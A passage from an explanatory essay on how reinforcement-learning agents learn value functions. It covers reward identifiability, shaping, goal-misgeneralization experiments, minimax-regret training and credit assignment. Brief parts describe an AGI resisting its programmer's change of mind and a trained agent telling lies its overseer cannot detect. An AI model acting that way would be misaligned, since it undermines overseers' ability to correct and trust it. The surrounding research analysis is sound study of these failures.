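Consider a single state with two actions, each of which ends the episode. Under a policy that picks either action half the time, rewards of 10 and 0 give the state a value of 5, and so do rewards of 5 and 5. The value function therefore doesn't determine the reward function, even with perfect knowledge of the policy and the dynamics. What it does determine is the average reward on the next step:

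$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,r \mid s\,\right] = V^\pi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,V^\pi(s')\,\right]$$

In the earlier chain, where A leads to B and B leads to a goal worth 10, the formula gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for A and 10 − 0 = 10 for B. Both answers are exact because each state has only one action. In the state with two actions, the formula gives 5 but does not determine how the 5 divides between the two actions.

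The best-policy value contains even less information about actions that the best policy avoids. It is 10 whenever one action gives a reward of 10 and the other gives at most 10, so it is the same whether the other action gives 9 or −1,000.

Action values would distinguish these cases, but *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that they determine only the expected reward of each action in each state. Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. Rewards of 8 for reaching X and 0 for reaching Y give the same action values as rewards of 4 and 4, or 1,008 and −1,000, because each pair averages 4.

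The difference is harmless until the dynamics change. If the action starts leading to X every time, its expected reward is 8, 4 or 1,008, depending on which reward function was the real one. Skalse and colleagues show more generally that, wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, a reward function inferred from action values could have any expected reward. This result holds only if rewards depend on the next state, because action values completely determine a reward that depends only on the present state and action.

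An agent can still learn the right value function for the rewards it receives. But even someone who reads that function perfectly may be unable to tell what the agent would find rewarding in an environment that works differently.

### From behaviour back to rewards

Behaviour reveals less than values do. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that a designer can change the rewards in a systematic way, called potential-based shaping, without changing the best policy. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, with 0 for states that end the episode, and replaces the reward r for moving from s to s′ with

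$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In the sum of discounted rewards along a path, the potential Φ of each state the agent enters appears once with a plus sign and, on the next step, once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, leaving only −Φ(s) for the starting state s. The agent's actions can't change that term, so every return from s shifts by the same amount. V(s) becomes V(s) − Φ(s), and the ranking of actions doesn't change.

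In the chain, let A have a potential of 0 and vary the potential of B:

| Potential of B | Reward from A to B | Reward from B to the goal | V(A) | V(B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

An observer who learns only the total return of each complete episode, which is always 9, can't tell these rows apart, so V(B) could be 10, 6 or 0. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that the returns of complete episodes can't rule out any shaping that gives the starting states a potential of 0. Intermediate values can therefore remain ambiguous even when the agent has seen every possible episode, if it sees only the totals.

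Shaping is only one of the changes that preserve the best policy. Skalse and colleagues describe all of them, and their description implies that almost any set of numbers could be the best-policy values. We can choose any value for each state that doesn't end the episode, then set the reward of each best action to the amount that the Bellman equation requires and make every other action worth 1 less. The best policy is unchanged, and its values are the numbers we chose. So if the rewards are unknown, perfect behaviour doesn't narrow down the values. Imperfect behaviour can reveal more if the agent makes mistakes less often when they lose more value, and does so in a known mathematical pattern. The frequency of each mistake then shows how much value it loses.

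Shaping leaves behaviour unchanged only if rewards and values change together, but a model-based planner may take its predicted rewards from one source and its final value from another. Suppose A also has an exit that ends the episode with a reward of 6. Going through B is worth 9, so it is the better choice. But a planner that uses the original rewards and a value of 6 for B computes 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for that route, and takes the exit. The value of 6 is correct for the shaped rewards but 4 too low for the original ones, which this planner uses.

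### The coin, the maze and the keys

The clearest evidence that networks do settle on the wrong candidate came from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents that stayed skilful in new levels but pursued something other than what had earned them reward, a combination called goal misgeneralization. Each agent consisted of an actor (a learned policy) and a critic, both built on the same image-processing network. The agents had no world model or planner, so the results show what a critic can learn but not how a planner would use it.

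In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Touching the coin gives the only reward, 10, and ends the episode. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps, so it could not succeed by memorizing a few routes. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and usually ignored the coin.

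They examined the critic separately by comparing its output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimated value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Without a coin, no reward is available, so the correct value at the end wall is 0. A map of which pixels influenced the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

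The actor had learned to move right, although the critic valued being at the wall. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, so an agent following the critic should have stopped there or come back. An agent that acts through a learned policy, as Dreamer does, could develop the same mismatch. A planner that used the critic to choose every move would presumably head for walls. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence about a critic, and even a perfect critic would not guarantee a good actor.

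In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it far more reliably in the test levels, and a higher percentage helped further. The researchers also calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it couldn't see it. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins missed the coin somewhat less often than this calculated rate, so the coin may have had a slight influence on its behaviour.

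A maze experiment gave similar results. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went there when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. Performance in fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer reliably predicted where the cheese was.

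In another maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line that was placed at random, so it could not rely on location. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. The agent went for the yellow gem in 89% of 102 cases, excluding those where the red line blocked the way. Either choice fits the training rewards, because the rewarded object was always both yellow and a diagonal line. Whether the agent learned the wrong goal depends on whether the designers wanted it to reach lines or yellow objects.

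In Keys and Chests, unlike these games, the proxy is a means to the reward. The agent collects keys, and each key opens one chest. Only opening a chest gives a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test levels, the agent collected every key before opening the last chest, which only delayed its reward. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

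Leaving discounting aside, the number of chests an agent can open is the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests. When chests outnumber keys, as they do during training, a value function that counts keys is correct. For example, an agent with 5 keys and 10 chests can open 5 chests. With 10 keys and 5 chests, the last 5 keys are worthless, but the same function still assigns them value.

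### What decides between the candidates

When several value functions fit the rewards equally well, other factors determine which one the agent learns. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points to the learner's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendency to find some patterns before others, and to chance effects such as a network's random starting weights.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy instead of the reward when the proxy uses simpler features or is denser, meaning that the agent encounters it more often than the reward. A far wall may be easier to detect than a small coin. In a level with plenty of chests, the agent's main task is finding keys, and each key gives it an earlier sign that reward is coming. The researchers compare this with evolution, which selects for descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They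 also cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more of the true reward when they trained on a proxy.

These explanations are plausible, but the experiments don't establish them, because none varied simplicity or density while keeping everything else the same. No one predicted, either, that the CoinRun actor and critic would learn different proxies from the same images and rewards.

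The candidate value functions do not have to fit the rewards equally well. In a grid game built by Shah and colleagues, an agent earns 1 for each apple, loses 1 whenever a monster catches it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. One agent was trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters early but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Its training had contained evidence of what mattered, since apples had given it reward and shields never had, but using that evidence would have made little difference to its training score. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

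An agent can also observe the reward and still not correct the mistake. In another of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot and collected repeated negative rewards, which were included in its inputs, but it had stopped learning.

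Continued learning can help if the environment allows recovery. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn without resets in worlds where it earned reward by cutting down trees, and where trees grew back more slowly the fewer were left. While the agent was unskilled, cutting faster was always an improvement. Once it became competent, it cut down all the trees in most of its worlds, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long stretch of almost no reward. When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent had no more rewards to learn from.

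### Training on levels that separate the goals

Later work tried to find the informative situations more systematically. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) let an agent look at 50 test levels without receiving any reward. Their algorithm compared these levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. An agent that maximized the average of the two got the coin in 65.42% of test levels. When a person picked the correct candidate, which takes one bit of information, the figure rose to 71.70%.

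An ordinary agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, and a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The method clearly helped, but the paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", overstates the result, because the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, even if some of those failures came from monsters and pits. The algorithm is also proprietary, and some of the researchers who tested it worked for the company that owns it.

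The most thorough follow-up is *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025). They call a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy reward does badly on the true reward. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy in every level has an average training return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops once an agent is within 0.01 of the best may produce this agent. If 90% of levels in deployment are distinguishing, and pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than 0.5 in each, the agent's average return there may be more than 0.45 below the best possible. The reasoning resembles that of the coverage bound, with rare levels in place of rare states.

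One proposed remedy is to train on regret, which is the gap between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses levels where regret is high, and the agent learns to reduce it. Since the agent can see which level it is in, some policy has zero regret in every level. If training gets the largest regret down to 0.01, the agent falls short of the best possible return by at most 0.01 in any mix of levels, even one made up entirely of distinguishing levels. An agent that ignored the cheese could not get its largest regret that low, because the adversary would keep choosing levels where the cheese is somewhere else.

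The guarantee assumes an adversary that can find the worst levels and measure regret correctly. To see how practical methods compare, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three small maze games: one with cheese usually in a corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of Keys and Chests. Ordinary training on randomly generated levels led to goal misgeneralization in the corner game and in Keys and Chests until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. In the dish game, 1% was enough to prevent it, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general threshold. Running ordinary training for much longer made it only slightly more robust in the dish game.

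The adversaries did better in most cases. In the corner game, all of them prevented misgeneralization when 1% of the levels were distinguishing. The strongest could also edit levels, and a separate program solved each maze to give it the exact best return. This adversary remained robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Outside such small games, the best return is usually impossible to compute, so the researchers also tried estimating it as the highest return that the agent had achieved in the level. This failed in Keys and Chests, where the adversary that could edit levels did worse than ordinary training. An agent that overvalues keys seldom achieves a high return in a level with few chests, so the estimate is too low and the level seems to offer little room for improvement. The researchers suggest that a value network's predictions might improve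 the estimates, but a critic that had also learned to value keys might misjudge the levels that the adversary should choose.

If none of the original levels are distinguishing, the method works only if the adversary's edits can create some that are. It also needs a reward function that gives the right answers in those levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge. Minimax-regret training brings an agent closer to its reward function even when that function rewards the wrong behavior. In the example of the lying agent, a good adversary would seek out lies that the overseer can't detect. The reward function would not punish those lies, so training would teach the agent to tell them whenever they increased its reward.

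### Treating value as reward

An accurate value function rates keys, shields and state B highly because of what they lead to, even though they earn little or no reward themselves. Problems can arise when a designer or a learning algorithm mistakes this value for a reward. In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes worries that something similar could happen inside an agent. In the example, a programmer who cares about climate change builds an AGI to do whatever the programmer wants. The AGI should value solving climate change as a means to that end, but it might come to value it as an end in itself, and then resist if the programmer changed their mind. Byrnes adds that the human brain doesn't seem to have a built-in distinction between means and ends.

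*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses an environment with three states to show that slightly confusing means with ends can do a lot of damage. A common state gives a reward of 0, an instrumental state gives −1, and a terminal state gives a large reward M. The agent can stay in the common state or try to leave it, which succeeds with a small probability ε on each attempt. From the instrumental state, it can stay or move to the terminal state. After the terminal state, it always returns to the common state.

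With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, an agent that always tries to move on spends an average of 15 steps in the common state, then one in each of the other two. It earns an average of 19 every 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. An agent that stops in the instrumental state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Because the instrumental state leads straight to the reward of 20, its value is about 16.8 higher than that of the common state. Suppose a designer uses a reward function that is 80% true reward and 20% value. If value is measured relative to the common state, whose reward stays at 0, the instrumental state now gives a reward of about 2.6 per step. Moving on gives an average of only 1.3 per step, because a long wait follows. The best policy under the new rewards is therefore to stay in the instrumental state, where the true reward is −1 per step. At these settings, the best policy switches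 when value makes up about 13% of the mixture. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed share of value, however small, can cause this switch if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

Potential-based shaping also rewards progress but avoids this problem. It adds reward when the agent enters a promising state and subtracts it when the agent leaves. When γ is below 1, it also subtracts a little for every step the agent spends waiting. Adding the value itself to the reward at every step, by contrast, rewards the agent for never finishing. A planner would have the same problem if it added the learned value at every imagined step instead of only at the end of the plan.

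The theorem covers only this three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures where highly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the agent can linger in valuable states with below-average reward. Their definition requires the reward function to be an exact mixture of reward and value, which they concede is unlikely for real reward functions.

Even a careful designer can introduce this confusion when a system learns its reward function from human choices. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and the usual algorithm assumes that the choice depends only on the rewards within each clip. According to Skalse and colleagues, if that assumption held and people's errors followed a known pattern, unlimited comparisons of clips of all lengths would reveal the reward for every possible transition. But people also care about where a clip is heading. If two clips each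 show a single step from the same state, a person may prefer the one that ends in the more promising position. An algorithm that accounts only for reward can fit this preference only by assigning that position a higher reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons of this kind, the learned reward function equals the value function up to a constant. In their three-state environment, an agent trained on this learned reward function stops in the instrumental state.

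Van Roy's lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (2025), give a practical example from Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key. An agent that learned its rewards from human comparisons climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Van Roy attributes this to people's preference for clips that showed progress up the ladder. This explanation fits the theory, but a single case can't rule out other causes.

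To address this, Van Roy proposes modeling each choice as depending on the rewards in the clip plus the value of its final state, and learning the reward and value functions separately. If both clips in every pair start from the same state, using shaping to move some of the value into the rewards, as in the table above, changes both scores by the same amount and leaves the choices unchanged. Separating reward from value then requires comparisons between clips that start in different states, or further assumptions about what the reward depends on.

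## Credit given to the wrong cause

When a reward differs from what the value function predicted, the learning algorithm has to determine which estimates to change. This is called the credit assignment problem. One part of it is identifying which earlier steps led to the reward. If an agent picks up a key and uses it to open a door a hundred steps later, it should learn that picking up the key mattered and that most of the steps in between did not. The other part is identifying which features of the situation led to the reward. In CoinRun, for example, the algorithm could credit the coin or the wall beside it.

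When several value functions fit the rewards, the rule for assigning credit helps determine which one the agent learns. A poor rule can also leave the agent with values that its own experience contradicts, because the correction is too slow or is obscured by noise.

### Which earlier step earned the reward

Learning rules differ in the target toward which they move an estimate. One-step TD learning counts one real reward before relying on an estimate, and Monte Carlo learning counts them all. Between them are n-step targets, which count n:

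$$G_t^{(n)} = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} R_{t+n} + \gamma^n V(S_{t+n})$$

The λ-return is a weighted average of all these targets. For an episode that ends at step T, it is

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1} \lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t-1} G_t$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD, and setting it to 1 gives the full return.

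Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor and receives a reward of 10 on the last step. There is no discounting, and all the estimates start at 0. After the first episode, the targets are:

| Position in the corridor | One-step TD | λ = 0.9 | Full return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last step | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 steps earlier | 0 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 50 steps earlier | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |

*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret et al., 2023) describes TD learning and related methods as treating closeness in time as a stand-in for cause. If an agent picks up a key, wanders for hundreds of steps and then opens the door, the last steps of wandering initially get far more credit than picking up the key.

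More episodes can correct this, but slowly. In the corridor, one-step TD with a step size of 0.1 takes about 500 episodes to bring the estimate 50 steps back to half its final value, and that number grows in proportion to the distance. In other tasks, the number of updates TD learning needs to correct its estimates can grow exponentially with the delay, as *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves.

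This error is a bias, since the targets contain wrong estimates and are therefore wrong on average. Full returns avoid this bias but have high variance, meaning they differ a lot from one episode to the next. Suppose the key adds 1 to the reward at the door, and at each step on the way the agent finds an apple worth 1 with probability 0.5. Over 100 steps, the apples give the return a standard deviation of 5. To measure the key's worth with a standard error of 0.5, the agent needs 200 episodes with the key and 200 without it. If the door is 1,000 steps away, it needs 2,000 of each.

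A higher λ in the λ-return carries information about a distant reward back to earlier states faster, but it also brings in more noise from the steps in between. Model-based agents handle this tradeoff differently. TD-MPC2 uses one-step targets, DreamerV3 uses λ-returns, and MuZero uses the final result in board games and ten-step targets in Atari.

The choice of training target can also affect the values the estimates converge to. Suppose the agent takes the key in half the episodes, but its internal representation in the corridor doesn't record whether it has the key. The door gives a reward of 10 with the key and nothing without it. Every corridor state is then worth 5 on average, so one-step TD gives both taking the key and leaving it a target of 5, however long the agent trains. Full returns give the correct targets of 10 and 0. With λ = 0.9 and the key decision made 10 steps before the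 rewarded step, the targets average about 6.7 and 3.3. The agent would learn that the key is useful but badly underestimate how useful.

### Moving the reward to the step that earned it

RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues built for long delays, changes the rewards so that the agent no longer has to wait for them:

1. The agent plays complete episodes and stores some of them, especially those with unexpected delayed rewards.
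2. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, learns to predict the return of the whole episode. It makes a new prediction at every step.
3. The change in the prediction from one step to the next becomes the new reward for that step.
4. A correction at the end makes the new rewards add up to the return that the agent really received.

In the key and door example without apples, the network predicts 5 at the start, because the agent takes the key in half the episodes. When the agent picks up the key, the prediction rises to 10 and stays there. The new rewards are 5 at the start, 5 for the key and 0 for everything afterwards. If the agent leaves the key behind, the prediction falls to 0, so that choice gets −5 and the total is 0. Each episode's total is unchanged, so the best policy is too, as with potential-based shaping. But the agent now learns about the key as soon as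 it picks it up, and if the network predicts perfectly, the expected future reward is always 0.

In one test, an agent started some distance from a bomb that would explode at the end of the episode. The agent received a small penalty for each step toward the bomb and a small reward for each step away. Reaching the bomb gave it a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end, so the best policy was to approach the bomb despite the penalties. RUDDER needed fewer episodes to reach 90% of the best expected return than Q-learning with λ = 0.9, Monte Carlo learning and a form of tree search at every delay, with 100 trials at each delay. Its advantage over Q-learning grew exponentially as the delay increased.

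They designed that task to expose the weaknesses of the other methods, and the results on 52 Atari games were more modest. For the Atari games, they added RUDDER to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that trains a policy with the help of a critic. The combination finished with a higher score than PPO alone in 29 games and a lower score in 23. The gains were large in four games that the researchers had chosen for their delayed rewards.

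RUDDER can itself give credit to the wrong step. If a late state shows that the agent succeeded earlier, the network can base its prediction on that state and ignore the action that caused the success. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away", and they counter it by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. They also warn that prediction errors can create spurious rewards. If a prediction rises by mistake, the agent is rewarded for whatever it was doing at the time. Pignatelli and colleagues find that methods of this kind consistently improve on TD learning in experiments but lack a formal guarantee that they assign credit better.

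Later methods redistribute the return in other ways. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share and relies on averaging over many episodes to separate the useful steps from the rest. Counterfactual credit assignment, which Pignatelli and colleagues also cover, is designed to remove the noise. It learns a summary of the later part of the episode that does not depend on the action in question, and compares the actual return with the return predicted from that summary. In the example with apples, the summary might be the number of apples the agent happened to find. Subtracting the apples' contribution would leave a clear difference between having the key and not having it.

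A better memory does not solve the problem on its own. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) separated memory from credit assignment by using two versions of a maze. In both, a clue tells the agent which way to turn at the end of a long corridor. In the passive version, the agent sees the clue at the start and only has to remember it. In the active version, the clue is one step to the left of the start, away from the corridor. The agent has to learn that this first step is worth taking, although it doesn't affect the reward until the end.

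Agents built on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, solved the passive maze even when they had to remember the clue for 1,500 steps. In the active maze, both they and agents with an older type of recurrent network failed once the delay reached 250 steps. The transformer agents could reach the end of the corridor and had enough memory for the task, so Ni and colleagues attribute the failure to credit assignment. An agent can therefore have the memory to recall an event without being able to learn that the event was important. Adding layers helped at delays of around 100 steps but not at long ones. These were small networks in agents without a world model, and the result is three years old, so it does not show how long a delay a large model-based agent could learn across.

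### Which feature earned the reward

Credit can go to the right moment and still go to the wrong thing. Suppose two features, such as a light and a sound, always occur together and are followed by a reward of 1. Only the light causes the reward. The agent estimates value as

$$V = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

where x₁ is 1 when the light is present and 0 otherwise, and x₂ does the same for the sound. After each episode, the agent corrects its weights in proportion to the error:

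$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,(r - V)\,x_i$$

Both weights start at 0. Since the features always occur together, both weights receive the same corrections. They rise until each reaches 0.5, where they add up to 1, the error is 0 and learning stops. The agent's predictions are correct for everything it has experienced. But it values the sound alone at 0.5 when it is worth 0, and the light alone at 0.5 when it is worth 1.

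Any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the rewards equally well. The rule ends at this pair because it never changes the difference between the weights. Earlier learning therefore affects the result. If the sound starts with a weight of 0.6 from a previous task, the weights end at 0.2 for the light and 0.8 for the sound. If the sound starts at 1, the light gets no credit because there is never an error to correct. Psychologists call this last effect blocking and have observed it in animal experiments. The update is essentially the rule Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 to explain it.

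The agent would learn to separate the light from the sound if it heard the sound alone and got no reward, or saw the light alone and got a reward. With a step size of 0.5, the first encounter with the sound alone lowers the sound's weight from 0.5 to 0.25. The pair then predicts only 0.75, so the next time they occur together, both weights rise by 0.125, leaving the light at 0.625 and the sound at 0.375. Each encounter with the sound alone, followed by one with the pair, removes a quarter of the remaining error in each weight. After ten such encounters, the error is below 0.03. But if the sound occurs alone in only one episode in a thousand, ten encounters take about 10,000 episodes.

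A neural network has far more than two weights and learns its own features, so it usually won't split credit equally, but the difficulty is the same.

### The supposed cause of a surprise

In *My AGI Threat Model*, Byrnes describes credit assignment as an implicit inference. When reward is higher or lower than expected, the learning algorithm in effect infers the cause from the agent's current understanding of the world and adjusts the value assigned to that cause. This inference can be wrong. Byrnes gives the example of the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she had found true love when she was actually coming down with the flu.

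The flu could have explained Barrett's feeling, but the date was the more obvious explanation. She soon learned that the flu was the cause. A simple TD learner that had raised the value of her companion would not benefit directly from this discovery, because its update rule changes values only in response to prediction errors. The discovery would improve its world model, but the companion's value would stay raised until further dates turned out less rewarding than predicted.

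Byrnes adds that the agent isn't trying to avoid these mistakes, since credit assignment is how it gets its motivation. An agent with goals has a reason to keep its world model accurate, because a plan based on false beliefs is likely to fail. But an agent that already wants to hear the sound has no similar reason to find out whether the sound deserves its value. Losing that desire would make it pursue the sound less, which is a worse outcome by its present values. Byrnes makes an exception for an agent that its designers have successfully given the goal of accepting correction, which might want its credit assignment to be accurate.

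He also mentions human superstition as an example of misplaced credit. In the classic experiment, from 1948, B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at regular intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed distinctive habits between feedings. One turned in circles, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. Skinner proposed that the food made each bird more likely to repeat whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, and so more likely to be doing it at the next feeding.

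John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment with more detailed records and published a different account in 1971. They found that activities such as turning took place mostly early in the interval. Most of the birds ended up pecking just before feeding, whether or not the food depended on it. Birds that had usually been doing something else when the food came also switched to pecking, which Skinner's explanation does not predict. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that much of the behaviour was what pigeons naturally do, depending on whether they expect food soon.

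If they are right, the pigeons are a weak example of credit given to the wrong cause. Food was about to arrive when the birds pecked, so their expectations may have been accurate. An artificial agent can also behave superstitiously without overvaluing its ritual. Suppose food worth 1 arrives whatever the agent does, all its action values start at 0, and it always takes the action with the highest value. If it happens to turn in a circle first, the value of turning rises above 0, and the agent keeps turning. Its estimate for turning approaches 1, which is correct. Its estimate for standing still stays at 0, which is wrong, because standing still would bring the same food. Odd behaviour therefore doesn't show which value is wrong, and in this case the agent gets no less food because of the error.

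### Measuring credit in language models

The most direct recent measurements of misplaced credit come from language models that learn to solve problems by writing out their reasoning. Although these are not model-based agents, their critic has the same task as the critic in a model-based agent. It is used only in training, to judge which steps the model should take more often, and no planner searches for text that it rates highly.

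In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) trained two language models with PPO on mathematics problems, rewarding correct final answers. They then compared the critic's estimates with a close approximation of the true value, which they obtained by having the model finish the problem 256 times from each intermediate step of a solution and counting how often it succeeded.

For the larger model on the harder set of problems, the critic was within 0.05 of this figure only about 65% of the time by the end of training, after starting much lower. It often gave high values to hopeless partial solutions and low values to good ones. The researchers also sampled five next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, its accuracy was little better than the 20% expected by chance.

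These critics looked well trained by the usual measure, explaining between 70% and 90% of the variance in returns. An example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the model solves easy problems 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, and that a good step raises these chances by 5 percentage points while a bad step lowers them by the same amount. A critic that recognizes only whether a problem is easy or hard explains more than 98% of the variation in the true values, but it would be almost useless for planning because it gives every possible next step in a problem the same value.

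The critic's errors grew as the reasoning went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data closely enough for the critic to rely on memorization, while later steps are more varied. Their method, VinePPO, has no critic. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and VinePPO uses their average reward as the value. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, and they identified the best next step far more reliably than the critic's did. Since the two training methods differed only in how they estimated values, the comparison shows how much the critic's errors hurt training. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third less time with the larger model and two-thirds less with the smaller one, even though each round of training took longer.

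VinePPO depends on being able to return to any earlier point, which for a written solution only requires giving the model the same text again. This is harder when a language model acts as an agent that browses websites or edits files, because repeating the text doesn't restore a deleted file or an earlier version of a web page. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published up to July 2026. Agents in this literature often take 10 to 100 turns before they receive a single reward. If a method spreads credit evenly, then when an attempt fails, a bad action on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of good actions that followed it.

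Some methods therefore use a signal that is easier to obtain. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes giving each of the agent's responses a surprise score, based on how improbable it was under the agent's own policy, and dividing that score by the episode's average. If three responses have scores of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the average is 0.4 and the results are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The method uses these results to weight two estimates of credit at each step. An improbable response may well be where the agent made an important decision, but it may also just be oddly worded. Zhang counts such signals as proxies until someone has checked them against what happens when the agent acts differently. The same applies to critics and to simulations in a learned world model.

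### Whether varied experience removes these errors

Enough varied experience will correct misplaced credit if the possible causes sometimes occur separately during training, the agent's internal representation distinguishes them, and the agent is still learning. The two-feature example meets all three conditions once the agent hears the sound without seeing the light. Its values will then improve, though how long the correction takes is uncertain. When the agent must assign credit over time, variety can also make the problem worse. For example, more kinds of apples along the way would add noise to the returns without providing any information about the key.

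More data of the same kind doesn't help when something hidden influences both the action and the reward. Zhang proves that in such cases a record of what the agent saw, did and received may not even reveal whether an action helped or did harm. For example, suppose a server is in mode A or mode B with equal probability, and the log does not record which. The agent always retried its request in mode A and always waited in mode B, and it succeeded every time. There are at least two explanations:

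- Retrying works in both modes, but waiting works only in mode B. Retrying is then better, by half a success on average.
- Waiting works in both modes, but retrying works only in mode A. Waiting is then better by the same amount.

Both produce exactly the same log, however long it gets. Zhang also proves that a direct comparison would settle the question. The experimenter restores the exact situation before the choice, tries each action, and continues the same way afterwards. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of what the action contributed. If the situation can't be restored, choosing at random between retrying and waiting would also work, because the choice would no longer depend on the hidden mode, and it would soon be clear which action succeeds only half the time.

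Random choices help only with things the agent can vary. If it can't produce the light without the sound, it can't run the experiment. It could use its world model to simulate the sound alone, but if the model was trained on the same experience, its training data contains no examples of what follows the sound alone, so its prediction would also be a guess.

If two features always occur together, giving credit to the wrong one does no harm, because the total is right in every situation the agent meets. Errors appear when one feature occurs without the other after training, and a capable planner may cause this itself. Suppose the agent finds an easy way to produce the sound without the light. Its value function rates the result at 0.5, so the agent may well choose this over an option that is really worth 0.4. If it is still learning, the lower-than-predicted reward will begin to correct the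 mistake, but only after the agent has carried out the plan.

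## When value learning converges and when it does not

In most of the examples so far, more experience corrected the value errors as long as it was varied enough and the agent was still learning. Those examples had only a few states or weights. In a neural network, an update that improves one estimate can worsen others, including estimates used as targets for later updates. Errors can then persist or grow even when the data are plentiful and the rewards fit only one value function.

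### What theorists have proved

The strongest guarantees apply to a table with a separate number for each state or, in Q-learning, for each action in each state. They require bounded rewards, a γ below 1, an agent that keeps updating every entry forever, and step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate. TD learning then converges to the true values of the agent's policy, and Q-learning converges to those of the best policy. Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof for Q-learning in 1992. If α_k is the step size for the k-th update of an entry, a suitable rate means

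$$\sum_{k} \alpha_k = \infty, \qquad \sum_{k} \alpha_k^2 < \infty$$

The first condition lets an estimate move as far as necessary, and the second makes random noise average out. Step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy both. A constant step size satisfies only the first, so the estimates keep fluctuating if rewards or transitions are random.

The convergence guarantee for tabular TD learning comes from discounting. Suppose γ = 0.9 and no estimate in the table is off by more than 10. A TD target is a real reward plus 0.9 times an estimate, so on average it is off by at most 9. Once every entry has moved to its average target, the largest error is at most 9. After another round it is at most 8.1, and with more rounds it shrinks toward 0.

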